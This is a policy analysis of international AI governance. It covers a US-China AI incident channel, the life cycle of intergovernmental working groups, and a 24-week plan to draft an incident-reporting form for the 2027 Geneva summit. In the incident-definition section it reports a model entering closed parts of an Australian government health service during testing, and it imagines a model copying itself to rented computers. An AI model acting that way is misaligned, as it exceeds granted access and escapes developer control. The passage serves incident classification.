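The trade channel has regular meetings and leaders with direct access to both presidents. Either government would also lose a lot by shutting it down. When China retaliated over Taiwan in August 2022, it cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact, including military talks, cooperation against drugs and climate talks, but not trade talks. Either government could suspend a separate AI dialogue with little loss, much as China did with the climate talks.

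But the trade talks may not always be so secure. In September the two sides extended their truce by only two months. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see new American restrictions on AI chips, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as threats to the improved relationship.

Including AI safety in trade talks also tempts each side to bargain with it. China could offer faster incident reports in return for better chips, or the United States could withhold information on testing until China bought more coal. The September proposal left out chip export controls, presumably to avoid this. Yet the Commerce Department tightened those controls on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting. The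 meeting still went ahead, so the relationship can withstand some disagreement for now.

Expertise is a smaller problem. Officials who negotiate tariffs can't judge whether a model's strange behaviour in a test is dangerous, but they can bring experts who can. The American experts would probably come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their Chinese counterparts may find this awkward because the center is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China.

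The trade channel seems a better place to negotiate the alert system than to operate it. Bessent and He could approve the rules and then hand the system to technical staff on duty day and night. The staff would promise in writing to keep answering even if the trade talks break down. Military incidents would need a separate line, and the two armed forces are already working on one. At the September summit, the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

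### Deciding what counts as an incident

The 2013 climate group began with projects that neither government found threatening. The nearest equivalent for AI is agreeing on what counts as a reportable incident. Christopher LaRoche points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (as summarised by EconoTimes) that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. One government could therefore mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

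A real case shows why the definition is difficult. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered parts of an Australian government service for health statistics that were not open to the public. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, should Washington have warned Beijing? The answer depends on whether the rule covers harm or loss of control:

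| Example | Report if the rule is "serious harm in the other country" | Report if the rule is "the developer lost control of the model" |
|---|---|---|
| A model under test enters a closed government system and does no damage | No | Yes |
| Criminals use a model to shut down a hospital in the other country | Yes | No |
| A model copies itself to rented computers and does nothing else | No | Yes |

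A government whose companies run many risky tests would have more to report under the second rule. Using both rules would cover all three cases but produce more messages, and staff may stop taking frequent warnings seriously.

Five technical experts from each country could make a start in about three months. Each team would review the same 30 invented incidents and mark those it would want to hear about within a day. The incidents both teams marked would become the first version of the rule. Neither side would have to reveal anything about its own models, which fits the advice of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution to start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

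Gilad Abiri criticizes the narrow task in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026). Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

The climate group went from its founding to the presidents' joint targets in 19 months, which supporters of starting small could cite as a precedent, but in 2014 both presidents wanted targets. Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he was also reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*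 (2026)). A working incident channel might eventually make release rules easier to discuss, but probably not while he holds that view.

### The doubts in Washington and Beijing

American sceptics see China as a rival that would gain from any information it received, and a useful alert reveals what a model can do and which safeguards failed. Bessent himself argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. China has also refused American calls in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers.

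China has its own reasons for distrust. The United States is asking China to report its failures while cutting off its supply of advanced chips, including access through data centres abroad. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that safety talks are another way to slow China down. China would also have no way to check whether American companies had told their own government everything.

Both sets of doubts are hard to answer, because nobody can verify an alert that was never sent. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but won't take "aggressive action together" because they value AI too highly as a means of competing. The experts in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) see more room for cooperation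 on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. If a model started attacking banks in both countries, for instance, each government would want to know quickly whether the other had launched it.

The sceptics' case would be weaker if each government named an office to run the channel, published the office's title and answered an unannounced practice call at three in the morning. These steps would require no agreement on thresholds, chips or what to call the technology. If the two governments can't complete them within a few months of the Miami summit, they are unlikely to achieve anything harder.

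## Closing a group or handing its work to a permanent body

The climate group that the United States and China founded in 2013 had no end date, and it lapsed four years later without anyone formally deciding what should happen to its work. If a mandate has an end date, governments have to decide whether to dissolve the group, renew it, or transfer its work to a permanent body.

It makes sense to dissolve a group that has delivered a finished product, such as a report. But many products need upkeep. For example, a format for publishing AI test results would have to change whenever testers invented a new kind of test, and a group that had dissolved at the Geneva summit could not update it.

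### Why governments set end dates

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos examines a random sample of agreements registered with the UN and finds that the typical one has an end date. Just over half of the environmental agreements have one, as do more than 80% of the economic ones. Koremenos disagrees with the common assumption among scholars of international relations that a permanent agreement is a more serious commitment than a temporary one.

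Koremenos argues that when governments can't predict who will gain from an agreement, a fixed term lets them join without the risk of being stuck with bad terms. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos reports that 60% of the 234 agreements in the sample involved a high degree of this uncertainty, and that these agreements were more likely to have an end date.

In one example, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, governments wanted export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia hoped to lock in their large shares, while African producers were growing quickly and expected to deserve more later. According to Koremenos, they could not have settled this dispute without an end date. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. The quotas eventually ended because the problems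 behind them had gone away, which Koremenos counts as a success.

*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing institutions, as well as uncertainty, affect whether governments choose a fixed term.

Uncertainty is high in AI, where nobody can say which tests or companies will matter in 2030. But an exporter with a bad coffee quota loses money every year and will insist on renegotiating, whereas a useless working group takes only a few days of an official's time, so a government may never complain about it. The main benefit of an end date for a working group is that somebody has to ask whether the group is still worth having.

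### Organisations that keep meeting

If nobody asks, a body can go on for decades. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and put each one into a category for each year:

- **Alive:** it meets at least once a year and makes some progress towards its goals.
- **Zombie:** it still operates fairly regularly, but achieves less than expected.
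- **Dead:** it never meets and has no visible activity, though it may still exist on paper.

All 70 organisations had promised freer trade among their members, so Gray could use trade to measure progress. A standard economic model predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial past. Gray classed an organisation as alive if it met and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted.

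Over the whole period, about 52% of organisations were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead. The 10% figure understates how many organisations eventually disappear, because one that collapses after 30 years is counted as alive or a zombie for those years. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 organisations of every type created since 1815 and found that 218 no longer existed.

Organisations can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body founded in the late 1980s, stopped holding meetings of its leaders in 1994. Algeria tried to revive it with a summit in 2001, but the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away and the meeting collapsed. The members met in full in 2012. Gray reclassified the union from "zombie" to "alive", partly because of that activity.

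Zombie organizations often change their names in the hope of a fresh start, and cooperation in Central Asia went through five name changes in about twenty years. A new name for the network of AI safety institutes is therefore not evidence of progress or decline.

Gray argues that organisations stay alive if they can attract good staff and let them act without constant political interference. Staff quality is hard to observe, so Gray used as a proxy the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for working in difficult cities. Organisations based in cities with more hardship pay were more likely to be zombies. Organisations whose staff could amend or veto proposals were more likely to be alive.

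This is indirect evidence. Governments may give staff more power in organisations they already care about, in which case the power would not be what keeps those organisations healthy. Gray partly addresses this by controlling for members' income, their conflicts and how similarly they vote at the UN.

The trade measure can also be misleading when an organisation has taken up more useful work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Members may also learn from each other at meetings that produce nothing an outsider could count. Supporters of almost any AI forum can claim this kind of learning, and the claim is very hard to disprove, which is a good reason to write down at the start what the forum should produce.

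### Three handovers in AI governance

#### The Hiroshima process

In May 2023, G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) and to hold discussions by the end of the year. On 30 October, two months before that deadline, the leaders published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

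The G7 has no permanent staff, so it gave the OECD the job of finding out whether companies followed the code. The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

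The May 2026 update came out alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that it draws on additional data sources, and that there are also efforts to make more use of the OECD's existing system for classifying AI incidents.

The OECD could keep improving the framework even after the leaders at Évian ignored the process, which is the main reason to transfer work to a body with its own staff. But the companies report on themselves and face no penalty for stopping. Some probably took part because the G7 was watching. If participation falls in later rounds, the process could become a zombie in Gray's sense, with a well-designed questionnaire that few important companies fill in.

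#### The Global Partnership on AI

Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020 to connect AI research with policy. It had expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts.

The OECD also had its own AI principles and expert network, so officials in the same ministries were following two sets of meetings on similar subjects. In July 2024, the members agreed in New Delhi to merge the partnership with the OECD's work on AI. The combined body had 44 members and kept the GPAI name. Countries outside the OECD, such as India and Singapore, take part on equal terms.

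This merger was easier than most because the two bodies already shared a host and many members. It reduced duplication, but it also spared governments the awkward task of saying publicly which expert groups had produced something useful and which should have closed. A group that merges also takes on the limits of the body it joins, including gaps in its membership, and China belongs to neither of these two bodies.

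#### The Council of Europe's two committees

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, used one committee to find out whether a treaty on AI was feasible and another to write it. The first worked from 2019 to 2021 and closed after adopting a feasibility study in December 2020 and a list of possible elements for a treaty a year later.

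The second committee started in 2022 and finished the draft in March 2024, a few months after its target of late 2023. The Council's ministers adopted the convention that May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day.

The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. A year after the ceremony it was still not in force. Once it is, the countries that have ratified it will hold regular conferences to follow up on it, so the convention will have its own permanent body.

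Closing the first committee gave ministers a chance to read the study and decide against a treaty before spending anything on negotiations. If a single committee had done both jobs, its members would have had an interest in finding that a treaty was feasible. The new mandate also allowed governments to replace people good at analysis with people good at negotiating.

The arrangement did not make the negotiations easier, though. Under the final text, each government can either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or address the risks from companies in another way. This is a large concession, because much of the most advanced AI comes from private companies.

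### Two routes to permanence at the UN

UN members have discussed attacks on computer networks in a series of temporary groups since 2004. Two groups ran in parallel from 2019, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. A single group open to every member replaced them in 2021, with a mandate until 2025.

Its members planned its successor well before the mandate ended. In July 2024 they agreed on the outline of a permanent body, and in July 2025 they settled the rest by consensus in a final report. The new body, the Global Mechanism, has a yearly session for all members, two smaller thematic groups and a review every five years. Governments had until the end of March 2026 to hold its first organisational meeting.

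The end date probably helped here. All the large powers wanted some kind of talks to continue, and none could be sure of getting its preferred format if the group expired without a replacement. Russia and the United States also remembered the two rival groups.

The Internet Governance Forum, which governments created at Tunis in 2005, took much longer to become permanent. It began with a five-year mandate, which the UN General Assembly renewed for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. The next review came 20 years after the UN summits on the information society. Tanner and colleagues report that it ended on 17 December 2025, when the Assembly adopted the outcome text by consensus. In that text, governments made the forum permanent.

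The forum negotiates no agreements, so none of these reviews could compare its results with what governments had asked for. Its supporters said the discussions were useful, and nobody had a strong reason to object. The forum also depended on voluntary donations, and a secretariat whose mandate may expire has trouble recruiting good people. If Gray is right about staff, frequent renewals could gradually cause the weakness that reviewers are supposed to look for.

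| Body | Original end date | What governments did | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima working group | End of 2023 | Finished early and passed reporting to the OECD | A reporting framework, updated in May 2026 |
| Global Partnership on AI | None | Merged it with the OECD's AI work in 2024 | A combined partnership under the old name |
| First Council of Europe committee | End of 2021 | Closed it and set up a second committee to negotiate | A convention, open for signature since September 2024 |
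| UN cybersecurity group | 2025 | Replaced it with a permanent mechanism | Yearly sessions and a review every five years |
| Internet Governance Forum | 2010 | Renewed it twice, then made it permanent in 2025 | A yearly forum |

Making a group permanent also changes what happens when governments disagree. If members decide by consensus, a single government can end a temporary group by refusing to renew it, or keep a permanent one open by refusing to close it. The cybersecurity mechanism works by consensus, so its five-yearly review could improve it but would probably not end it. The effect is weaker for bodies that depend directly on the General Assembly, because the Assembly can vote.

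Some governments prefer short mandates even for groups they like, perhaps because each renewal is a chance to ask for something. Russia did this at the latest renewal of the autonomous weapons talks.

### The UN's AI panel and its Dialogue

The General Assembly will soon have to make this choice for its own AI bodies. The experts on the UN's scientific panel serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Global Dialogue has only one more session scheduled, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

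Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised treated this as the end of the mandate, but the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is less clear-cut. It provides for the Dialogue to meet "annually" but fixes a time and place only for 2026 and 2027. It also allows the Assembly, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, to decide whether both bodies continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates that review to September 2027.

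The Dialogue doesn't expire automatically in May 2027, and the panel's future isn't settled. If nobody arranges a Dialogue session for 2028, the panel's co-chairs could still brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Their audience would be diplomats in New York, without the companies, researchers and campaigners who attend the Dialogue.

#### The case for keeping it

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva in July 2026 for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Many of those countries have never had a seat at the G7 or the OECD, and the Dialogue is the only place where they discuss AI governance on formally equal terms. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions before the first session came from Asia and Africa. If the Dialogue closed, countries outside the G7 and the OECD would go back to learning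 about decisions that others had made.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can address shared concerns, compare the approaches of the G7, the OECD and others, and perhaps make those approaches compatible. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies child protection as a prominent theme in the first co-chairs' summary.

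A permanent Dialogue would be easier to staff and plan for. Small countries could send the same official every year, and a government could take two or three sessions to prepare others to discuss a difficult subject instead of trying to finish by May 2027.

#### The case against

Aneja and Gupta value the Dialogue for widening the conversation, but point out that it cannot turn what people say there into enforceable commitments. Researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms under discussion, so another chance to describe them adds little. They also regard the absence of the United States as a serious weakness. "Absence" is slightly too strong, since a White House adviser spoke in Geneva, but the United States sent nobody more senior.

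One proposed remedy is to build towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits. The Dialogue's openness is its main strength, but it makes such measures harder to agree on. The Center on International Cooperation acknowledges this when it describes the struggle to get beyond "the lowest common denominator".

Governments disagree about the main purpose of the Dialogue. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, does not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all want AI grounded in human rights law. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the session, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other participants ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues think wider access to AI technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments. Such commitments would be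 useful to many countries but would fall well short of governing the most capable systems.

Funding is also a problem, because the resolution asks the UN to support both bodies "within existing resources". The UN office that does much of this work has secured only a handful of posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI*. A permanent forum with few staff, no power to decide anything and a guaranteed yearly meeting would have a good chance of becoming what Gray calls a zombie.

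#### What to decide in 2027

The Dialogue has one product to deliver, a set of "common understandings on priority areas" that governments are meant to agree on before the review of the Compact. Its new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations to make that agreement possible.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists areas of convergence after the first session, including the view that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. This is not an encouraging start, because it is hard to imagine anyone disagreeing with that view. If the consultations end with more statements this general, there will be little reason to make the Dialogue permanent. The case for permanence will be much stronger if governments agree on even one specific thing to do together, such as a common way to report harm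 to children.

September 2027 is too early for a permanent decision, because the Dialogue will have met only twice. The Assembly could instead arrange a third session in 2028 to receive the panel's next report, and then decide on both bodies together before the experts' terms end in February 2029. The staff would face another year of uncertainty, but the delay would follow Koremenos's logic, since nobody can yet tell what governments will need from such a forum in the 2030s. If the Assembly wants a longer arrangement, a five-year term with a review would be safer than a permanent mandate.

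### Signs that a group should end

The strongest sign that a group should close is that nobody has used its last product. If members can't name anything that product changed, another report will probably go unused too, however good the group's experts are.

Another sign of decline is that governments send more junior people. Gray lists this alongside fewer meetings and unfilled staff posts. Attendees' rank is a poor guide for technical groups, where a minister would not help, but it works better for forums whose whole purpose is to bring decision-makers together.

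The wording of renewals is also informative and easy to check. If governments have given a group the same task twice in a row, the group either failed to do it or had a task that nobody can finish. An open-ended task may well be necessary for a group that monitors something, but a group that was supposed to write a text should have to explain why the text is unfinished.

Inactivity alone is weak evidence that a group should be closed. Some bodies exist for emergencies, and an incident channel between Washington and Beijing might be working as intended even if it carried no messages for a year.

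A host unsure whether a group should continue could ask which governments would propose it again today, with the same task and members, if it had already closed. Most officials find it easier to decline to start a group than to close one, though the result is the same. If three or four governments would propose it, they could continue as a smaller group and let the others leave.

The decision to close a group should name who keeps its documents, who answers questions about them and who may change the product, to avoid gaps like those in the nuclear security record after 2016. For the format sketched for the Paris Call, the network of AI safety institutes would be the obvious custodian, because its members would use the format in their own tests and would be the first to notice when it no longer fitted. The nine governments would have to ask the network before the Geneva summit, because the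 group would no longer exist afterwards.

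## A worked schedule for the Geneva summit of June 2027

Suppose the nine governments that signed the Paris Call and Switzerland, the summit's host, set up a working group to write a common form for reporting serious AI incidents in time for the Geneva summit. None of the ten has proposed such a group. If it starts on Monday 4 January 2027, it has 24 weeks until the summit opens on Monday 21 June.

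A form suits such a short schedule because the governments do not first have to agree on who must report or what happens to a company that doesn't. They only have to describe incidents the same way, so that an official in Ottawa can understand a report from Tokyo.

### A mandate in 100 words

> Ten governments establish a working group to write a voluntary form, at most two pages long, for reporting serious AI incidents. Each government appoints one official. The group will test the form on 20 past incidents and send the final version to the OECD by 7 June 2027. It will not decide who must report. At the Geneva summit, each government will announce whether it will use the form, and the group will then dissolve. The OECD will maintain the form. On 1 November 2027, each participating government will report how many incidents it received and what needs changing.

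The OECD is the receiving body because it already runs the Hiroshima reporting and classifies AI incidents. Two of the ten, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, are not OECD members, so the OECD would have to promise them an equal say in later changes, as India and Singapore have in the Global Partnership on AI. It should also publish the form openly, so that China could use it without joining anything.

Somebody would have to ask the OECD in December 2026. If it refused, the group would need another receiving body before January.

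### Working back from 21 June

Planning backwards from the summit leaves enough time for the later steps. A planner who starts from January tends to give the drafters as long as they like and leave the ministries only a few days to read the draft. All the dates below are Mondays.

| Date | Weeks left | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | 0 | Each government's answer on whether it will use the form |
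| 7 June | 2 | Final text, sent to the OECD |
| 31 May | 3 | Comments from capitals |
| 26 April | 8 | Revised draft, sent to capitals |
| 29 March | 12 | Results of the trial, for the review |
| 15 February | 18 | First draft, for the trial |
| 18 January | 22 | Chair and three staff |
| 4 January | 24 | Mandate in force |

The last two weeks are for translating the final text and briefing ministers. Members should not negotiate during this time, and the chair should tell them so in January.

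**Consultation in capitals.** Five weeks is a short time for this step, because in each country the ministries for digital affairs, health and the interior may all have to agree on which office would receive the reports. The group can't speed this up because its members don't control those ministries.

**Trial on past incidents.** Each of the 20 incidents goes to officials from three countries, who fill in the form without seeing each other's answers. That makes 60 forms, or six for each government. If their answers to a question differ, the question is probably unclear.

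The trial should include some incidents that nobody fully understands. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions recently suffered a cyberattack that is still under investigation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) relays the prime minister's view that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. An official filling in the form on the first day could not have answered "Was AI involved?" with yes or no, so the form needs a "suspected" box. It probably also needs two parts, one to send within a day and one for later. A planned British law would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, which gives the drafters a realistic limit to test.

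The staff have four weeks to write the first draft. They can start from the OECD's classification and the new international standards that the British AI Security Institute has promised to publish before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

**Chair and staff.** Two weeks is enough only if the sponsors have already chosen the chair and staff. Ambassador Thomas Schneider of Switzerland is a plausible chair. He recalls in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that he led the negotiations among 55 countries on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Negotiating a form should be easier.

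### The review at week 12

The halfway point falls on Easter Monday, 29 March, which is a holiday in most of the ten countries, so the members would meet on Tuesday, 30 March. Groups are often most willing to change course around the midpoint of their work. The chair should ask the members whether officials in different countries can fill in the form the same way, and whether any government has found an office that would receive the reports.

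The members should agree in January on what they will drop if the draft is late, before anyone knows whose favourite question is at risk:

1. If the first draft is up to two weeks late, the trial covers ten incidents instead of 20.
2. If the trial shows that officials can't agree on how severe an incident was, the form leaves out the severity scale and asks for a plain description of the harm.
3. If there is still no usable draft by the review, the group writes a single page with five questions: what happened, when, which AI system was involved, who was harmed, and whom to call.

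The consultation in capitals is not on the list. A shorter form is still useful, but if ministries have had no time to read a longer one, they will probably give a polite answer in Geneva and do nothing afterwards.

### What Switzerland wants from its summit

The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Council, the summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. An incident form belongs under the second priority.

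The person to convince is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025 and is now the Council's delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations, and her tasks include encouraging initiatives that the summit might produce. The federal department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the administrative work.

Both supporters and sceptics of working groups with deadlines can quote Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of that department. In July 2026 he called for AI governance that works in practice and includes developing countries (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). In September he told a business audience that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI (Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026)).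 A host trying to attract investors may not want to spend much of the programme on accidents.

Recent preparations have also covered data sharing, the energy use of data centres and access to computing power, which Indian and Swiss participants discussed at an official pre-summit event in Bengaluru (Free Press Journal, *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties*, 2 December 2026). Supporters of an incident form would therefore have to ask for a place on the programme early, preferably before the group starts.

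Money is tight but probably sufficient. The existing federal budget covers the summit's costs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). If three staff cost 75,000 francs each for the half-year, they would cost 225,000 francs in total, less than 4% of the 6 million planned for the main event. The ten governments could split that bill. They should not let AI companies pay it, since many of the reports would be about those companies. The Swiss similarly bar sponsors' contributions from influencing the summit's agenda or political outcomes.

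### New York in May

The second UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May, one week into the consultation in capitals. It runs back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2027*, so many officials from outside the group will already be in New York.

The chair could present the draft form at the Dialogue and ask whether a small country with no AI safety institute could fill it in. This would fit the advice in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) to spend the months before the second session preparing more structured material for it. But the chair should not ask the Dialogue to endorse the form, because that would turn a discussion among ten governments into a negotiation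 among 193, seven weeks before the deadline.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that AI would be at the top of the agenda, with the aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact". The compact would rest on four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
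- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second principle overlaps with the form. Ideally, the Geneva summit would produce a tested document in June, governments would use it for a few months, and Britain could present the results in Manchester. *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November, but the British announcement gives no date. If Sputnik is right, the mandate's first reporting date falls 26 days before the leaders meet, which is enough time for the OECD to write a short summary.

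Britain may also prefer to launch a form of its own. A prime minister who has promised a compact needs something to put in it, and a form that governments have already adopted in Geneva would make a weaker announcement.

The British government is also struggling to agree internally on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). It plans to seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). So by June, British companies are unlikely to have a general legal duty to report AI incidents, and the form would have to work for those that report voluntarily.

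Agreement is also harder to reach in the G20 than in a group of ten. The "AI Prosperity Objectives" (G20, 2026), which members agreed in September 2026 under the American presidency, begin with productivity, factories and jobs. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says Burnham's difficulties include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. These are reasons to finish the form in Geneva and take it to the G20 afterwards, when there will be some experience of using it.

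### How far AI could move in 24 weeks

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it succeeds at half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about threefold during the group's twenty-four weeks and about a hundredfold during a two-year negotiation. Twenty-four weeks is about 5.5 months, or 1.53 doublings, which multiplies time horizons by about 2.9. Two years is 6.67 doublings, which multiplies them by about 102.

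| Negotiation | Length | Growth in time horizons at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| Incident form for Geneva | 24 weeks | About 3 times |
| The same form, finished for Manchester | 47 weeks | About 8 times |
| Autonomous weapons talks, to 2028 | 2 years | About 100 times |
| A negotiation as long as the one from Durban to Paris | 4 years | About 10,000 times |

The last row mostly shows the danger of extending a trend. The best public models in November completed tasks of up to 27 hours. Ten thousand times that is 270,000 hours, or well over a century of full-time work. Nobody has a way to test models on a task that long.

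Even the two-year figure depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead, they would grow tenfold in two years, not a hundredfold. Over 24 weeks, the same change would reduce growth only from a factor of 2.9 to 1.7. A second advantage of a short deadline is therefore that the drafters don't need an accurate forecast.

The measure has other limits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones as models improved. And a model that can work three times as long won't necessarily cause three times as many incidents.

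The trend could also speed up. In the letter that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, the AI Security Institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The institute considers it highly uncertain how far this will go.

#### Fixing the procedure, revising the thresholds

An even shorter deadline would not help much. In 12 weeks, time horizons would still grow by a factor of 1.7, and the group would have to give up either the trial or the consultation in capitals. The group would do better to separate the parts of the form that AI progress could make obsolete from the rest.

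Suppose the form asked for a report whenever criminals got hold of a model that could do 40-hour software tasks. In November, the best public models could do 27-hour tasks. At the current pace, they would reach 40 hours around late January. By the time the group had a first draft, the threshold would cover models that anyone could use, so it would no longer separate serious incidents from ordinary ones.

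The form should therefore specify only who reports, to which office, how quickly, and who may change the rules. A one-page annex would set the technical thresholds, and the OECD would revise it every six months, starting on 1 November 2027. At the current pace, time horizons would grow about threefold between revisions, compared with tenfold if revisions were yearly.

To stop each revision from becoming a new negotiation, the governments could agree that a change takes effect unless four of the ten object within 30 days. They might accept this for a voluntary form, but probably not for one with fines attached.

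Thresholds based on harm would need less revision. "A hospital had to turn patients away" will mean the same in 2029 as in 2027, whatever the models can do by then. The drafters should define serious incidents by harm wherever they can, and use measures of model ability only for near misses, where no harm has occurred.

Thresholds also limit the number of reports. Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. If all of these counted as serious on the form, the receiving office would get more reports than it could handle.

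### Where the plan would probably fail

| Failure | Early sign | When it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Britain develops its own incident form for the G20 | The AI Security Institute's new standards define an incident differently from the OECD | Mid-December 2026 |
| Nobody takes on the work | No named chair | 18 January |
| Members can't agree on which incidents count | The first draft contains two rival lists | 15 February |
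| Companies won't share the details | The same boxes stay empty throughout the trial | 29 March |
| The Swiss programme has no room | No slot in writing | 26 April |
| Governments welcome the form but don't use it | They haven't named an office to receive reports | 31 May |

The dispute over which incidents count is the most likely of these. Ten governments will disagree about scope if ministers in one of them already do. There is a good case for including discrimination by hiring software, and also for limiting the form to cyberattacks and loss of control. If the first draft has two lists, the chair should ask the group to test both on the same 20 incidents to see which produces reports that somebody would act on.

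Companies may also be less forthcoming than their public statements suggest. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript of the committee's session, in which Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, tells the prime minister that Anthropic recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic signed the Paris Call, so the group can't assume that signatories will provide the details it asks for. In January it could ask each of the five or six largest developers to describe one past incident on two pages. A company that isn't willing to do this is unlikely to report a new incident within a day.

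Pressure from Washington would be harder to spot. The United States is not one of the ten, but Britain needs American consent for its compact and might want to avoid annoying the White House in June. If a British official suggests moving the governments' answers from Geneva to Manchester "for coherence", the other nine should ask what would change by November. They could also go ahead without Britain.
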